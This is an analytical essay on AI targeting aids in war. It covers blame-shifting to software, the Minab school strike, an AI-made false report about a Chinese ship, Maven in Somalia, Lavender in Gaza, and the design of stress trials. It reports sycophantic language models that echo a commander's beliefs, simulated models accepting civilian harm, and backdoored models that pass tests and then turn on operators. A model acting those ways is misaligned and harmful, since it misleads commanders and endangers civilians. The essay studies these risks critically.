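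The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project in which researchers watched participants decide whether to use lethal force in realistic simulations. The researchers concluded that people who work with an AI tool may not always take its data into account, contrary to what most researchers assume.

### Machine advice as cover against blame

Staff may also follow a system to protect themselves. Writing for the Modern War Institute, the Army psychologist Michael Hay argues that a commander who follows his own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, but if he followed an AI recommendation, he can say he used the most advanced tool available. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) similarly calls AI a "permission structure" for targets.

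In the formula, this protection lowers the weight the officer gives to a wrong strike. If that weight falls from nine to three while the weight of a missed target stays at one, the threshold drops to 75%, the same as when pressure tripled the weight of a missed target. If both changes occur, the threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 3), or 50%, and the officer will strike whenever the target is more likely real than not.

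The officer loses this protection when he rejects the software's advice, because the system may keep a record of it. He might therefore approve weak target nominations that the software recommends and refuse strong ones that it doesn't.

Hay cites a study in which people who relied too heavily on AI were more likely to pass responsibility to it and spent less time evaluating its explanations. He warns that civilian results may not apply to combat.

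The largest military experiment on the subject found the opposite. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. If they had seen machine advice as good protection against blame, they should have been more willing to follow the system.

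When participants received more detailed information about the recommendations, the gap in approval rates between human and machine sources disappeared. The researchers say the explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Equal approval rates don't prove this, since a detailed explanation could also persuade people to approve a wrong target.

The experiment is good evidence against assuming that soldiers automatically defer to a targeting system. It is weaker evidence about the effect of fear of blame, because participants' decisions could not kill anyone or end their own careers. Fear of blame could also explain why participants avoided the machine's advice, if they thought trusting software would be hard to defend after civilians died.

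Lushenko found that officers who favoured congressional approval for AI trusted it more, by 0.14 on his scale, but the result was only weakly significant. He suggests that such approval may help shield commanders from blame, though he did not test that explanation.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff School, argue that officers cannot delegate responsibility to a machine or shift blame to it. Drawing on Aristotle's view that people form their character through repeated action, they warn that officers who habitually defer to AI may lose the judgement needed to overrule it. They also consider it imprudent for officers to routinely ignore useful tools.

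### Language models that agree with their users

Suppose a commander believes that the enemy will attack in the north and asks for a summary of the evidence. A language model may write a summary that persuasively supports his view, even if most of the reports suggest an attack in the south. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. The commander may mistake the summary for an independent assessment when it mostly repeats what he already believed.

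If the model would write a supportive summary whether or not the claim is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the summary should not change anyone's mind. Suppose an officer is 75% sure that an object is a launcher, which is odds of 3 to 1. He asks a model that agrees with everyone, but treats its agreement as three times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. His estimate rises to 9 to 1, or 90%, and the nomination passes the original threshold although he has no new evidence.

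Recent civilian research suggests this danger is realistic. Defense One describes a February 2026 Princeton paper that found a popular chatbot's default behaviour had an effect similar to showing people only evidence that supported their views. Users became more confident but got no closer to the truth. In January, researchers at Wharton found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. Neither study used a military task.

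Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose military actions. All three models attacked civilian objects, and a measure of the civilian harm they accepted rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 late in them. These models are now old, but the results are a reason to test models on targeting. Because the models acted on their own, with no user to please, the results do not show whether a model would agree with a commander to please him. No public experiment appears to have tested whether a model changes a military assessment to suit the officer who asks for it.

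Language models can also make their users' reasoning more alike, according to a paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory that Defense One has described. If three analysts use the same model and give their commander the same conclusion, the commander has fewer than three independent opinions.

However, a language model might make it easier to disagree with a commander. A captain may not want to tell a general that his plan rests on a mistake. The staff can instead have a model write the best case against the plan and attach it to every assessment, though the general may choose not to read it.

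### The case for demanding commanders

Commanders can't wait until they are certain, and a staff that fears blame may be too cautious. If analysts refuse to nominate any target they are less than 99% sure of, they are treating a strike on the wrong target as 99 times as bad as a failure to strike a real one. A commander who considers it nine times as bad would be right to push them towards 90%, because the launchers they leave alone will fire at someone. Ringquist and Thompson also point out that when seconds count, a person can use judgement to fill gaps in the data and accept a risk based on experience the AI lacks.

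Clear demands can also focus a staff's work. After Mosul fell, Central Command's daily intelligence summary grew from a few pages to well over ten, and its leaders cut it to two or three. Some analysts saw this as a way to control the content, but others told the House Joint Task Force that it was a legitimate improvement. Fine considered the change reasonable but criticised the leaders for not explaining it. Some of his witnesses thought the heavier editing was necessary and productive.

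CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that people deliberate less when they associate success with the speed and scale of targeting. An order for twenty targets by noon encourages that association, because a staff that finds only two good ones has failed. If the commander instead asks the staff to report by noon which enemy batteries could hit the river crossing, they know where to look. They will have done what he asked even if the answer is "two" or "none that we can find".

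## When the pressures combine: failures in recent operations

Staff who are short of time and working from old records may also face a commander's demand for targets. Public evidence on such combined pressures comes mainly from a strike on an Iranian school, a false report about a Chinese ship, the early use of Maven in Somalia and Israel's Lavender system in Gaza. None of these cases involved an enemy of comparable strength, and many of the details come from anonymous officials.

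### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab while it was in session. Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), while UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that the United States was responsible, but the government has not publicly accepted the finding.

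The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International, cited by Livingstone, used satellite images to date the wall between the school and the compound to between 2013 and 2016. The fullest account of the strike, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, reports that the separate walls and entrances seem to have been complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. This part of the case is well established because anyone can buy such images and check them.

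The account of what happened next comes from unnamed officials. As early as 2019, an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. That database, which is used in targeting, still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven identifies potential targets using military databases and open sources, according to Defense One (2026). Staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

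Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staffs needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of this work took several minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not make clear why.

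No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut most of the units that do this work by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Even at ten minutes per target, one person would need about 167 hours to review 1,000 targets, while ten people would need about 17. Planners had also decided not to involve the specialists, whose reviews had been routine in recent years but were not required. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

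The officials described smaller decisions that added up, rather than one catastrophic one. To see how this can happen, suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are out of date, and each target passes through four independent checks that each catch half the errors reaching them. On average, about one bad record gets through. With only two checks, five get through. But if every reviewer relies on the same database entry for a target, none can catch an error in it, and all 20 bad records get through however many reviewers there are.

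### Did people or software fail at Minab?

In March, before the inquiry's findings were known, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), they said analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. Reuters found that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

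Albergotti's sources considered the compound a deliberate target, meaning one that staff select in advance. It had probably been on a list that Central Command built over decades. People would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have requested a software comparison of old and new images if they noticed anything odd. Nobody has established whether they did.

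The September account also attributes the bad record to people, but it says staff later relied too heavily on Maven, which Albergotti's article does not report. The September sources were directly involved in the inquiry, so they were in a better position to know. However, they said they could share only limited information, and readers cannot check their description against the report. Officials may also prefer an explanation that spreads the blame among software, staff cuts and political haste.

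Time pressure cannot explain the whole failure. The old classification stayed in the database for about nine years, nearly all of it before anyone was rushing to finalise targets for this war. The rush probably removed a last chance to find the error.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can examine more material than people can. We can test that argument with a hypothetical program that compares old and new images of 1,000 sites, of which 20 have changed their purpose. The program flags 95% of these 20, but also 30% of the others, because many sites gain a roof or lose a tree over nine years. Only 19 of the resulting 313 flags matter, but ten reviewers could spend ten minutes on each flag and finish in just over five hours. The program would therefore be useful despite a precision of 6%, provided that someone ran it before the strike.

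Palantir, which makes Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it. If this happened at Central Command, users could have relied on Maven for a check on the data that it did not perform, even if it worked exactly as Palantir had promised.

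Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the new functions have already caught some anomalies. This suggests that an automatic check was feasible, though it does not show that these functions would have caught the error at Minab.

The role of language models is also unknown. CBS News could not verify whether the military had used Anthropic's Claude in the strike.

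UN investigators judged the failure more harshly than the American officials did. They found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published its own report by mid-November 2026. The officials who spoke in September said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. In October, senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the investigation was still going on. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee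 within 30 days of completion, and a Senate draft also calls for its release. In November, *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, from Iran's Mehr News Agency, still described the Pentagon as investigating.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. On 18 September, CNN disclosed that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). CNN's story relies on four unnamed sources, and Central Command did not immediately respond to questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

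The error began when an analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

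Commanders treated the report like any other and began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that military aircraft were already in the air.

Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the original intelligence behind the report. They discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, an error no one had caught at any earlier stage, and called off the boarding.

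The public accounts do not explain why they took that closer look. If the military always re-examines the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, its checks worked, although very late. But if they looked again only because one official happened to have doubts, the military might not catch the next false report in time.

What kind of mistake the chatbot made is also unclear. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, meaning the model made something up. But the model might have misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest or repeated an error in the intelligence it received. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* notes that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether a better model would have avoided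 the mistake.

The second use of AI, to format the report, may have done as much harm as the first. The formatting added no evidence about the cargo, but it made the chatbot's answer look like the work of an analyst who had checked the sources. A reader who trusted the report more because of its format made the same mistake as the officer who treats an agreeable model's support as confirmation.

The rarity of such cargo should have been a warning too. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons, and a chatbot recognises every such cargo but raises a false alarm for one harmless manifest in 1,000. Among 10,000 ships it would raise about 11 alarms, and ten would be false. The odds of a true alarm were probably better for this ship, because the analyst may already have had a reason to suspect it. The calculation still shows why a startling answer needs more checking than an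 ordinary one, even from a model that is almost always right.

According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before but did not say how many. One source told CNN that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Officials also said the government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

### Did Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

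Minab and the ship are single incidents. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026) compares two periods of American strikes in Somalia, before and after Maven's algorithms arrived there in December 2017. The arrival date comes from Katrina Manson's reporting. Shabibi did the study for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, together with The Intercept. The table takes the study's main figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per 100 strikes are calculated from those figures.

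| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the rise in strikes, and about 19 to the rise in deaths per strike.

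The change in how often strikes harmed civilians could be due to chance. The two rates are one in seven of 64 strikes, or about nine, and one in five of 153 strikes, or about 31. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

A larger problem is that the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. This removed the requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Shabibi acknowledges all of these changes.

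The number of strikes was also rising before Maven could have had much effect. In Trump's first year in office, the United States carried out at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia, more than three times as many as the year before, according to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*. Maven reached Somalia only near the end of that year.

The study's two periods therefore differ in more than the use of AI. The first includes about 15 months under the old rules and nine under the looser ones, which then applied throughout the second. A fairer comparison would start in April 2017, so that the same rules applied before and after Maven arrived. It would also include Yemen, if Maven reached the forces there later. Even then, the small number of strikes would make a moderate effect hard to detect.

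Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses it. According to the study, it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The early algorithms in Somalia also worked so badly that analysts soon stopped using them for a while, and Maven is very unlikely to have caused any deaths during that time.

The death counts are also uncertain. *Appendix A* (2023) lists Airwars' sources as American and Somali news media, military statements, human rights groups and Somali social media. An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths in incidents that American forces have confirmed or that at least two credible sources report. The American military had confirmed five deaths. The new study's minimums for just four years add up to 104, more than the archived page's minimum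 of 91, so the study may include reports with weaker sourcing or records that Airwars added later.

For these reasons, the study cannot show that AI caused more civilian deaths. It is better evidence against the claim that introducing Maven made strikes visibly safer for civilians, since the recorded harm per strike did not fall. But the looser rules could have hidden a real improvement. Palantir responded to the study that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the company does not appear to have offered figures for Somalia.

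### Lavender in Gaza: review times and error rates

The Somalia study has no record of which strikes used AI. The dispute over Lavender, the system that reportedly marked 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, is about how carefully people checked its output and how often it was wrong.

Most of the criticism comes from a 2024 investigation by +972. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The investigation also reported that the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. Early in the war, staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then approved the system for wide use.

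The Israeli military denies this account. It said in 2024 that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described the software as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports that checks lasted seconds.

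The two sides contradict each other about what the system does, but both could be partly right about the checks. The army may require an independent examination that some officers skip. The two sides may also be timing different steps. Twenty seconds could be the time one officer took to give final approval after another analyst had spent an hour on the file, or it could be the only check anyone made. An outsider would need the logs of individual cases to know which explanation is right, and Israel has not published them.

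At 20 seconds each, ten reviewers could go through all 37,000 names in less than 21 hours. A check of the person's sex can catch an error only if the system has marked a woman. The investigation's examples of errors included police officers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Confirming that the person was a man would not reveal most of these errors.

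Staff took the sample from people the system had marked, so the reported 90% is an estimate of precision, the share of those people who were marked correctly. If it is correct, about 3,700 people on the whole list were there by mistake. If staff checked 300 people, the usual margin of error would put the number between about 2,600 and 5,100. These figures assume that the list stayed as accurate as it was when staff sampled it. If the army later lowered the threshold for marking someone, as it might have when it ran short of targets, the share of errors would probably have risen.

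The 10% also excludes cases in which the system identified a militant correctly but the strike hit a building he had left, or killed his family along with him.

The published evidence supports a serious concern about hurried approval but does not establish a typical review time or a current error rate. The Israeli military could settle much of the dispute by releasing a random sample of cases, with the time of each step and the result of a later check.

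### Successes are harder to document

Failures reach the public more easily than successes. Journalists can visit a ruined school, but they seldom learn about a strike that staff called off because software flagged a problem. A list of known failures therefore can't show how often AI support fails.

The best-documented success is probably the retraining of Maven's models for Ukraine in 2022, but nobody has published how many of the possible targets the Americans then relayed turned out to be correct.

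A 2019 night raid in Syria shows how the same event can look like a success or a failure. American special forces were attacking the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

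The detection was correct and fast. But a survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. A test of object detection would count the vehicle as a true positive whether or not its passengers were fighters.

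American strikes in Iraq in February 2024 are a similarly mixed case. Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, this was the first such public statement about individual strikes. The Iraqi government said the strikes had hit its own security forces and civilian sites. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student. Neither side has published enough to show how many of the targets were right.

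Outside targeting, Fortune (2024) reports that Rhombus Power, an American contractor, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance with 80% certainty. The company's software had also summarized evidence for possible criminal cases in a 2019 operation called Sable Spear. The Defense Intelligence Agency's director of AI at the time said this would have been impossible without AI.

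The forecast is impressive if it was the only one the company made. But a company that gives ten warnings with 80% certainty and is right twice can also report two correct forecasts. To judge the company's method, an evaluator needs all its forecasts, including those for events that never happened. Sable Spear provides more direct evidence that AI saves work, though a criminal investigation allows far more time for checking than a war does.

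Most of the American strikes on the first day of the Iran campaign have produced no public report of a mistake like the one at Minab. Supporters of Maven can fairly ask how many of these strikes a staff without it would have got wrong. Nobody can yet answer, because a strike may have hit the wrong target without any public report, and The Straits Times reports a series of further civilian-casualty incidents in the following months.

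### Which stresses were present

The table shows which stresses of a large war were reported in each of the four main cases. "Not reported" means that the public accounts do not mention a stress, but it may still have been present.

| Case | Deception | Lost or stale data | Fatigue | Time pressure | Command pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab school | Not reported | Yes: satellite images show that the classification was out of date | Not reported | Yes, according to unnamed officials | Yes, according to unnamed officials, who described a demand for an overwhelming assault |
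| Chinese ship | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Maven in Somalia | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Unclear: looser rules and approval at lower levels |
| Lavender in Gaza | Not reported | Reported: phones that had changed owners | Likely, according to RUSI | Reported by +972's sources, but disputed | Reported by +972's sources, who described demands for more targets |

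The ship's row is the most surprising. An ordinary question to a chatbot nearly led to an armed boarding of a Chinese ship, with no reports of enemy deception, lost communications or an impatient commander. The war may have made the analyst tired or hurried, but there is no public account of that.

Minab is the clearest example of stresses that worsen one another. Suppose a staff checks 1,000 targets, and a full check catches 70% of out-of-date records while a hurried one catches 40%.

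| | 5 records out of date | 20 records out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Full check | 1.5 errors get through | 6 errors get through |
| Hurried check | 3 errors get through | 12 errors get through |

Haste alone adds 1.5 missed errors to the baseline of 1.5, and bad records alone add 4.5. An evaluator who tested them separately and added both increases to the baseline would expect the staff to miss 7.5 errors when both occur, but the staff would miss 12.

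### What carries over to a war between peers

Out-of-date records would probably be a greater danger in a war between peers. The 2019 note about Minab did not reach the targeting database even in peacetime, with the networks intact. Jamming and dispersed headquarters would leave many more observations in systems that cannot exchange data. Buildings would also change use within days as armies occupy some and civilians shelter in others.

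However, a larger share of the targets in such a war would be guns, vehicles and headquarters in the field, and staffs rely more on recent sightings than on old lists to target these. The risk of another Minab would be mainly among fixed targets in towns.

The error about the ship could happen in any war in which analysts use language models, but it may be harder to correct in a large one. Officials had time to reread the evidence behind a single alarming report, while a staff facing several enemy corps might receive dozens of such reports a day. A peer adversary could also write some of the documents that a chatbot searches, and a mistaken attack on its forces could widen the war.

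The numbers from Somalia and Gaza apply less well to large-scale war. Both campaigns targeted armed groups whose members live among civilians, and Lavender reportedly picked out individuals in a population that Israel watched closely. An error rate for identifying people from their phones is weak evidence of how well a model recognises rocket launchers.

The table's columns for deception and fatigue are nearly empty, though a peer adversary would probably impose both. The war in Ukraine shows that armies deceive one another constantly, but none of the four cases includes a reported attempt to deceive the software or its users. Only the Lavender case includes any suggestion of fatigue.

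## Running a realistic trial and setting rules for use

As far as public accounts show, none of the four recent cases involved all five stresses of a large war. To learn how its staff and software would cope, an army has to create those stresses itself in a trial where mistakes kill nobody. The evaluator first names the decision the system supports and fixes how much error the army will accept. Fixing this before seeing the results matters because an evaluator who already knew them could choose a figure that the system happens to meet. The evaluator then compares people alone, the system alone and the two together, adds the stresses, measures the results and sets limits on use.

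### One decision and one limit

A trial can establish only how well a staff using Maven makes a particular decision, such as which vehicles photographed in the past hour should go to the commander as probable rocket launchers. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) advises commanders to ask how clearly anyone has defined what a system should and should not do. The paper raises concerns about language-model products that seem to offer an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to drones. Operators are likely to use such a product for tasks nobody has tested. Each task needs its own trial, which is a good reason to approve only a few tasks.

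The acceptable error has to cover both false alarms and misses. For the launcher decision, an army might require that no more than 5% of the nominations reaching the commander are wrong, and that the staff find at least as many launchers as they would without the software. The commander and the legal adviser should set these figures because they, not the supplier, answer for the strikes. The limit could be looser for ammunition deliveries, where mistakes are easier to correct.

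### People alone, the system alone and the team

Comparing the team's results with those of people alone and the system alone shows where a problem lies. If the team does worse than people alone, the army should not use the software for that decision under those conditions. If the team does worse than the system alone, people may be rejecting too much correct advice or running out of time, and a better display or more training might help.

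A fair comparison gives everyone the same material and the same time. People working without the software should have their usual tools and recent practice with them. No staff should see the same case twice, and half should start with the software and half without it, because people usually improve during a trial. Only deception and lost data change what the system receives, so testing it alone takes just four conditions, which it can run through overnight.

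### Adding the stresses

To simulate deception, a red team hides some vehicles, sets out realistic decoys and plants false reports, while the trial's controllers keep a record of the truth. DARPA's SABER programme attacks vehicles and drones, but a trial of intelligence work also has to include the analysts. To imitate lost communications, the controllers cut some feeds without warning and let others deliver old data that look current. They create time pressure by releasing nominations in bursts. An officer can play an impatient commander, using a script to keep the demands the same in every session.

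Fatigue takes the longest to produce. Bailey Weis, a former Marine, told Air Force Times that differences between people emerge through cumulative fatigue, lost sleep and repetition, not in a single event. A trial therefore needs a week or more of short nights, with medical supervision and participants free to withdraw.

Each stress can be present or absent, so five stresses make 2⁵ = 32 conditions. Testing each stress separately would take less effort but would miss combined effects, like that of haste and old records in the Minab example. Suppose the limit on wrong nominations is 5% and a trial gives these results.

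| | Links working | Links cut |
|---|---|---|
| Ample time | 1% wrong | 2% wrong |
| Little time | 3% wrong | 8% wrong |

Cutting the links adds one percentage point to the baseline and haste adds two, so simple addition would give 4%, which is within the limit. The actual figure is 8%, which is over the limit, although each condition is tolerable alone. The extra four points come from the interaction between the two stresses.

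A half-size design can measure every such pair with 16 conditions. The evaluator can, for example, keep only the conditions with an even number of stresses: one with none, ten with two and five with four. To estimate the effect of fatigue, the evaluator compares the eight conditions that include it with the eight that don't. The overall average, five separate effects and ten pairwise interactions make 16 quantities to estimate. Since 16 conditions are only just enough for this, the evaluator has to run each one more than once to see how much the results vary by chance.

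The design works only if interactions among three or more stresses are negligible. Otherwise, the evaluator can't separate each pair's interaction from that of the other three stresses. For example, what looks like fatigue and lost links making each other worse might come from deception, haste and command pressure acting together. As a simple safeguard, the evaluator can add a seventeenth condition with all five stresses. If the team does much worse in it than results from the other 16 predict, the assumption has probably failed and the evaluator should run the remaining conditions.

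Fatigue also complicates the schedule because the evaluator can't vary it from hour to hour, as they can with a staff's communication links. The evaluator has to assign whole staffs at random to short or normal sleep. With four tired staffs and four rested ones, the sample size for estimating fatigue's effect is eight, however many nominations each staff reviews.

### How many cases are enough?

If a team makes no serious error in 300 cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, under the rule of three. At a 1% rate, the chance of 300 cases in a row without a serious error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the team would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

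If the 300 cases are spread over 16 conditions, each condition gets about 19. Even with a perfect score in one condition, such as tired staff and cut links, the true error rate there could still be about 15%.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent, but a staff that has misunderstood the situation may repeat the same mistake all night. Suppose ten staffs each review 30 cases, and results within each staff are slightly correlated (0.1). Statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.9. The 300 cases then carry about as much information as 77 independent ones, and finding no errors is still consistent with an error rate of roughly 4%.

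To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of wrong recommendations that staffs accept, an evaluator also needs about 200 wrong recommendations with the stress and 200 without it. Each of the 16 conditions helps to estimate every effect, so 25 wrong recommendations per condition are enough. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the staffs have to review 4,000 in total. At ten minutes per recommendation, that would take ten reviewers about 67 hours each. Detecting an interaction of ten percentage points would take about four times as many recommendations.

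Including more wrong recommendations would shorten the trial. But if staff see that half the advice is bad, as it was in the West Point study, they will probably treat it differently from advice that is nearly always right.

No number of clean cases can rule out every danger. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally in tests but work against their operators when a particular trigger appears. If the trigger never occurs in the trial, even 3,000 clean results are no evidence that the model is free of this kind of tampering.

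### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what can go wrong between the software and its users.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | Share of the wrong recommendations that staff approve |
| Right advice rejected | Share of the right recommendations that staff dismiss |
| Verification time | Minutes spent checking a recommendation, not counting its wait in the queue |
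| Age of data | Time from the sensor's observation to the decision, for the oldest important source |
| Recovery after lost links | Minutes until staff notice the loss, until they work correctly by another method, and until the map is right again after the link returns |

Averages can hide the worst cases. If nine checks take one minute each and the tenth takes 31, the average is four minutes, even though nine of the ten were hurried. The evaluator should publish the full range for each measure and separate results for each condition.

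### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best-documented American trials of AI planning aids are the Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. Software developers spend about two weeks with battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, and build tools for one part of the managers' work. In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger version called MASH, which linked three tools. Most of the published details come from the Air Force's own public affairs staff.

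| Experiment | Comparison | Published result | Reported stresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Crews without tools, then the crews with tools | Decisions seven times faster, machine errors "on par" with human errors | Time pressure |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Crews without tools against crews with them | 30 times as many options, accuracy "on par" | Time pressure |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | People's plans against software's plans | 97% of the best tool's plans valid, 48% of people's | Time pressure, unfamiliar tasks |
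| MASH, May 2026 | Informal, before and after the tools | Faster decisions, no error rates | None clearly reported |

DASH 1 had a sensible basic design. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that battle managers first worked through a scenario with only their existing tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. The software dealt with more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. But everyone used the software second, so some of the gain could have come from practice. The operators had also helped the developers refine the tools during the sprint.

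Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems within an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person checking one solution per minute would need 100 hours to review 6,000. One tool would have needed only a single adjustment to raise its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, which shows how quickly testing can improve software. At 70%, though, 90 of every 300 solutions would be invalid. Major General Robert Claude gave The War Zone an example of such an error, in which the software proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

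The strongest result for AI comes from DASH 3, where people took about 19 minutes to produce their plans and evaluators judged fewer than half of them valid. The best tool was up to 90% faster and almost always produced a valid plan. The people and the AI tools both received about 20 pages of background before the experiment. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, said that people often forgot or misremembered the new information under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. This is good evidence that stress can increase AI's advantage, because stress doesn't affect the software's memory.

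Ohlund also gave reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately chose tasks outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and allowed one hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People who normally work with classified data had to use unclassified substitutes. The team behind the winning tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. That preparation would also take time in a war, so a trial should include it in the total.

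The 97% is also the best tool's score, not a typical one. Henley counts seven development teams in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans, and 90% of plans were valid on average, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one tool would score 97% or better (29 or 30 valid plans) by luck. The Air Force has not published the number of plans or the other tools' scores, so outsiders can't tell how much luck contributed. Testing the best tool again on new problems would help show whether its score was mostly luck.

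DASH 3's headline figures compare people with software but don't cover the two working together. One participant called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. A useful next step would be to measure how often people turned such plans into valid ones, and how long that took.

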